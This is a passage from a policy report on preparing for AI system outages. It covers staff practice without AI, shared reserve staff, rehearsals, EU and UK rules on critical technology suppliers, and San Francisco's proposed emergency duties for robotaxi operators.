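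What people practise probably matters more than how often they practise. The airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with thinking than with flying by hand, and rehearsing familiar faults did not seem to help. An office team should therefore use unfamiliar cases to practise finding out where a task stands and what has gone wrong with it.

A firm can make practice less disruptive by choosing when to do it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when the pilots were not busy. Office staff can also decide a case themselves before they see the AI's answer, which keeps most of the AI's accuracy. For example, an employee who handles 20 cases a day might do one of them this way and spend ten extra minutes on it. But she may try less hard when she knows the AI's answer is coming,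 and she won't learn what a whole day without AI is like.

Newcomers have no skill to maintain, so they need a different precaution. If 10% of staff leave each year and every replacement works without AI for the first three months, then 2.5% of all working time goes without AI. With a 4-point loss of accuracy during that time, average accuracy falls by 0.1 points, half as much as with the practice days. Under the earlier assumptions, only 35% of staff after ten years would ever have done the job by hand. With this rule, all of them would have, though some would be badly out of practice.

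### Reserve staff

Firms can save money by sharing reserve staff, but the saving depends on their systems failing at different times. Suppose ten firms each need 20 extra people for urgent work when their AI is down, and each firm's AI is down 1% of the time. Separate reserves would take 200 people. If the failures are independent, a shared pool of 40 would be too small for a total of only about one hour a year. At $60,000 a person, each firm would pay $240,000 a year toward the pool, compared with $1.2 million for its own reserve. But if one fault stops all ten systems, each firm gets four people instead of the 20 it needs.

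A better option is to train people who already work at the firm and whose usual tasks can wait. If 20 such people each practise for five days a year, the firm loses 100 working days, or about $27,000 in salaries. This works only if the same outage does not make their own tasks harder. For example, an auditor who relies on the failed model may have urgent problems in her own work.

The evidence that reserve staff help is weak. In the Swedish hospital breakdown, the department with a full extra team had much shorter delays than the one with a single extra junior doctor. But the second department also had no way to track its patients, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to staffing.

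### Rehearsals

A tabletop exercise, in which people sit together and talk through an emergency, is cheap and can show that nobody knows who is in charge. It is unlikely to show that a hotline cannot take 30 calls or that nobody can print a notice, as Norsk Hydro's staff discovered in a real attack. A firm has to switch something off to find faults like these.

Some software companies routinely cause failures in their own systems to test them. Netflix built a tool that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Trout and colleagues include such "chaos testing" among the checks that insurers could require before they cover AI agents.

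A full rehearsal leaves a backlog like that of a real outage. On the earlier figures, the backlog from a rehearsal lasting one working day would take eight working days to clear. A two-hour rehearsal would leave a backlog that takes 16 hours to clear, and may be long enough to find out whether the passwords, telephone lists and paper forms work. The firm can also rehearse one branch at a time, but then the other branches can help, which they could not do if all had lost the same service.

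Small incidents can serve as rehearsals at no extra cost if somebody acts on what they reveal. On 8 June 2025, six months before the San Francisco blackout, the city activated its emergency operations centre. According to SFMTA, the city's transport agency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company before it dealt with the problem. The same thing happened on a larger scale during the December blackout.

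### What EU law requires

Firms tend to prepare too little because other people bear part of the harm when they fail, which is the main argument for rules.

Since January 2025, DORA has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, test their continuity plans at least once a year, and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important function. Shelby points out that these duties cover AI systems that support financial services, as they do any other technology.

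The law also deals with suppliers that many firms share. EU supervisors have designated 19 technology companies as critical and oversee them directly. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. One criterion for designation is how easily customers could replace the supplier, according to the National Law Review. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI developers too, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

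It is less clear how much control designation gives regulators. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about European regulators' power over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The supervisors mostly make recommendations. If a supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of it. The threat is not very credible, because many firms would then lose the same service on the same day, which is what the law is meant to prevent.

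Under DORA, each firm's plan is also checked separately, which can miss plans that would fail if many firms used them at once. If 50 banks that rely on one AI provider all name the same rival as their fallback, each plan may pass its test, but when the provider fails, the rival has to take on all 50 banks at once. Supervisors could find this problem by adding up how many banks would move to each fallback provider, which would probably be more useful than checking each plan again.

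The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them safely. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to take effect from August 2026, but Shelby reports that a provisional agreement in May deferred them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

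This duty could help with wrong answers, provided the overseers really check them. Reed and colleagues warn that people who have to approve an AI system's decisions may in time rubber-stamp them. The duty does much less for a failure shared by many firms. The Act requires somebody to be able to stop the system, but the oversight duty does not require the organisation to have enough people to do the work afterwards. An insurer whose staff can handle a fifth of its claims could comply fully and still be unable to stop its system without leaving most claims unhandled. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the Act concentrates on protecting individuals, and think that current rules may not go far enough on systemic risk.

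### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's critical third parties regime regulates suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually acts on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, which jointly oversee the designated suppliers.

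Designated suppliers have to follow six fundamental rules, according to Out-Law News' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They also have to share information with the firms they serve and rehearse their incident plans with some of those firms. These joint rehearsals are valuable because a firm rehearsing alone cannot find out how a supplier would cope if all its customers called at once.

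By the end of November 2026 the Treasury had designated nine suppliers, none of them a specialist AI developer. The first four, in July, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, as Wraight reported. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended earlier in the year that the Treasury designate AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Google and Microsoft also sell AI through their clouds, but designation does not automatically cover those models, because the regulators oversee only specific services that matter to the whole financial system.

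According to HM Treasury (2024), a Bank of England committee began monitoring the risk from shared suppliers in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that more direct oversight was needed. The regime's first designations came nine years after the monitoring began. Adding a supplier is faster now that the law exists, and there is no legal limit on how many can be designated, though the government expects the number to stay small.

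Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers, and the regime does not cover hospitals or power companies. A broader law may follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Testing might find a dangerous flaw before it affects everybody, but it would not increase the number of hospital nurses who can work without the system.

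### San Francisco's proposals for robotaxis

San Francisco wants rules that deal directly with many robotaxis stopping at once. In February 2026 SFMTA, writing also for the city's police, fire and emergency departments, asked the California Public Utilities Commission to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on new duties for robotaxi companies. Each company would have to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the affected public agencies about it, and update it as the fleet or service area grows. Companies would also have to test their plans with the agencies in tabletop exercises and, if asked, on the road.

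Scaling the duties to fleet size is sensible, since Waymo's confirmation checks caused serious trouble only after its fleet had grown. Requiring the same plan from every company would either burden a start-up with 20 cars or demand too little of a company with thousands.

The city also wants data on how many cars stop, where and for how long. Because Waymo's detailed records are confidential, the city cannot tell which stops were near a fire station or a hospital. Waymo is reasonably worried about competitors, but the stops happened on public streets, and the emergency services need to know where to expect them. The city wants cooperation to be compulsory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit.

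These proposals would mainly require staff time and some awkward disclosures, which seem minor compared with an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. But their benefit is unproven. They also cover one company's plan at a time, while the city expects several more companies on its streets. An earthquake might stop all their fleets at once, and companies with good individual plans could all be counting on the same tow trucks.
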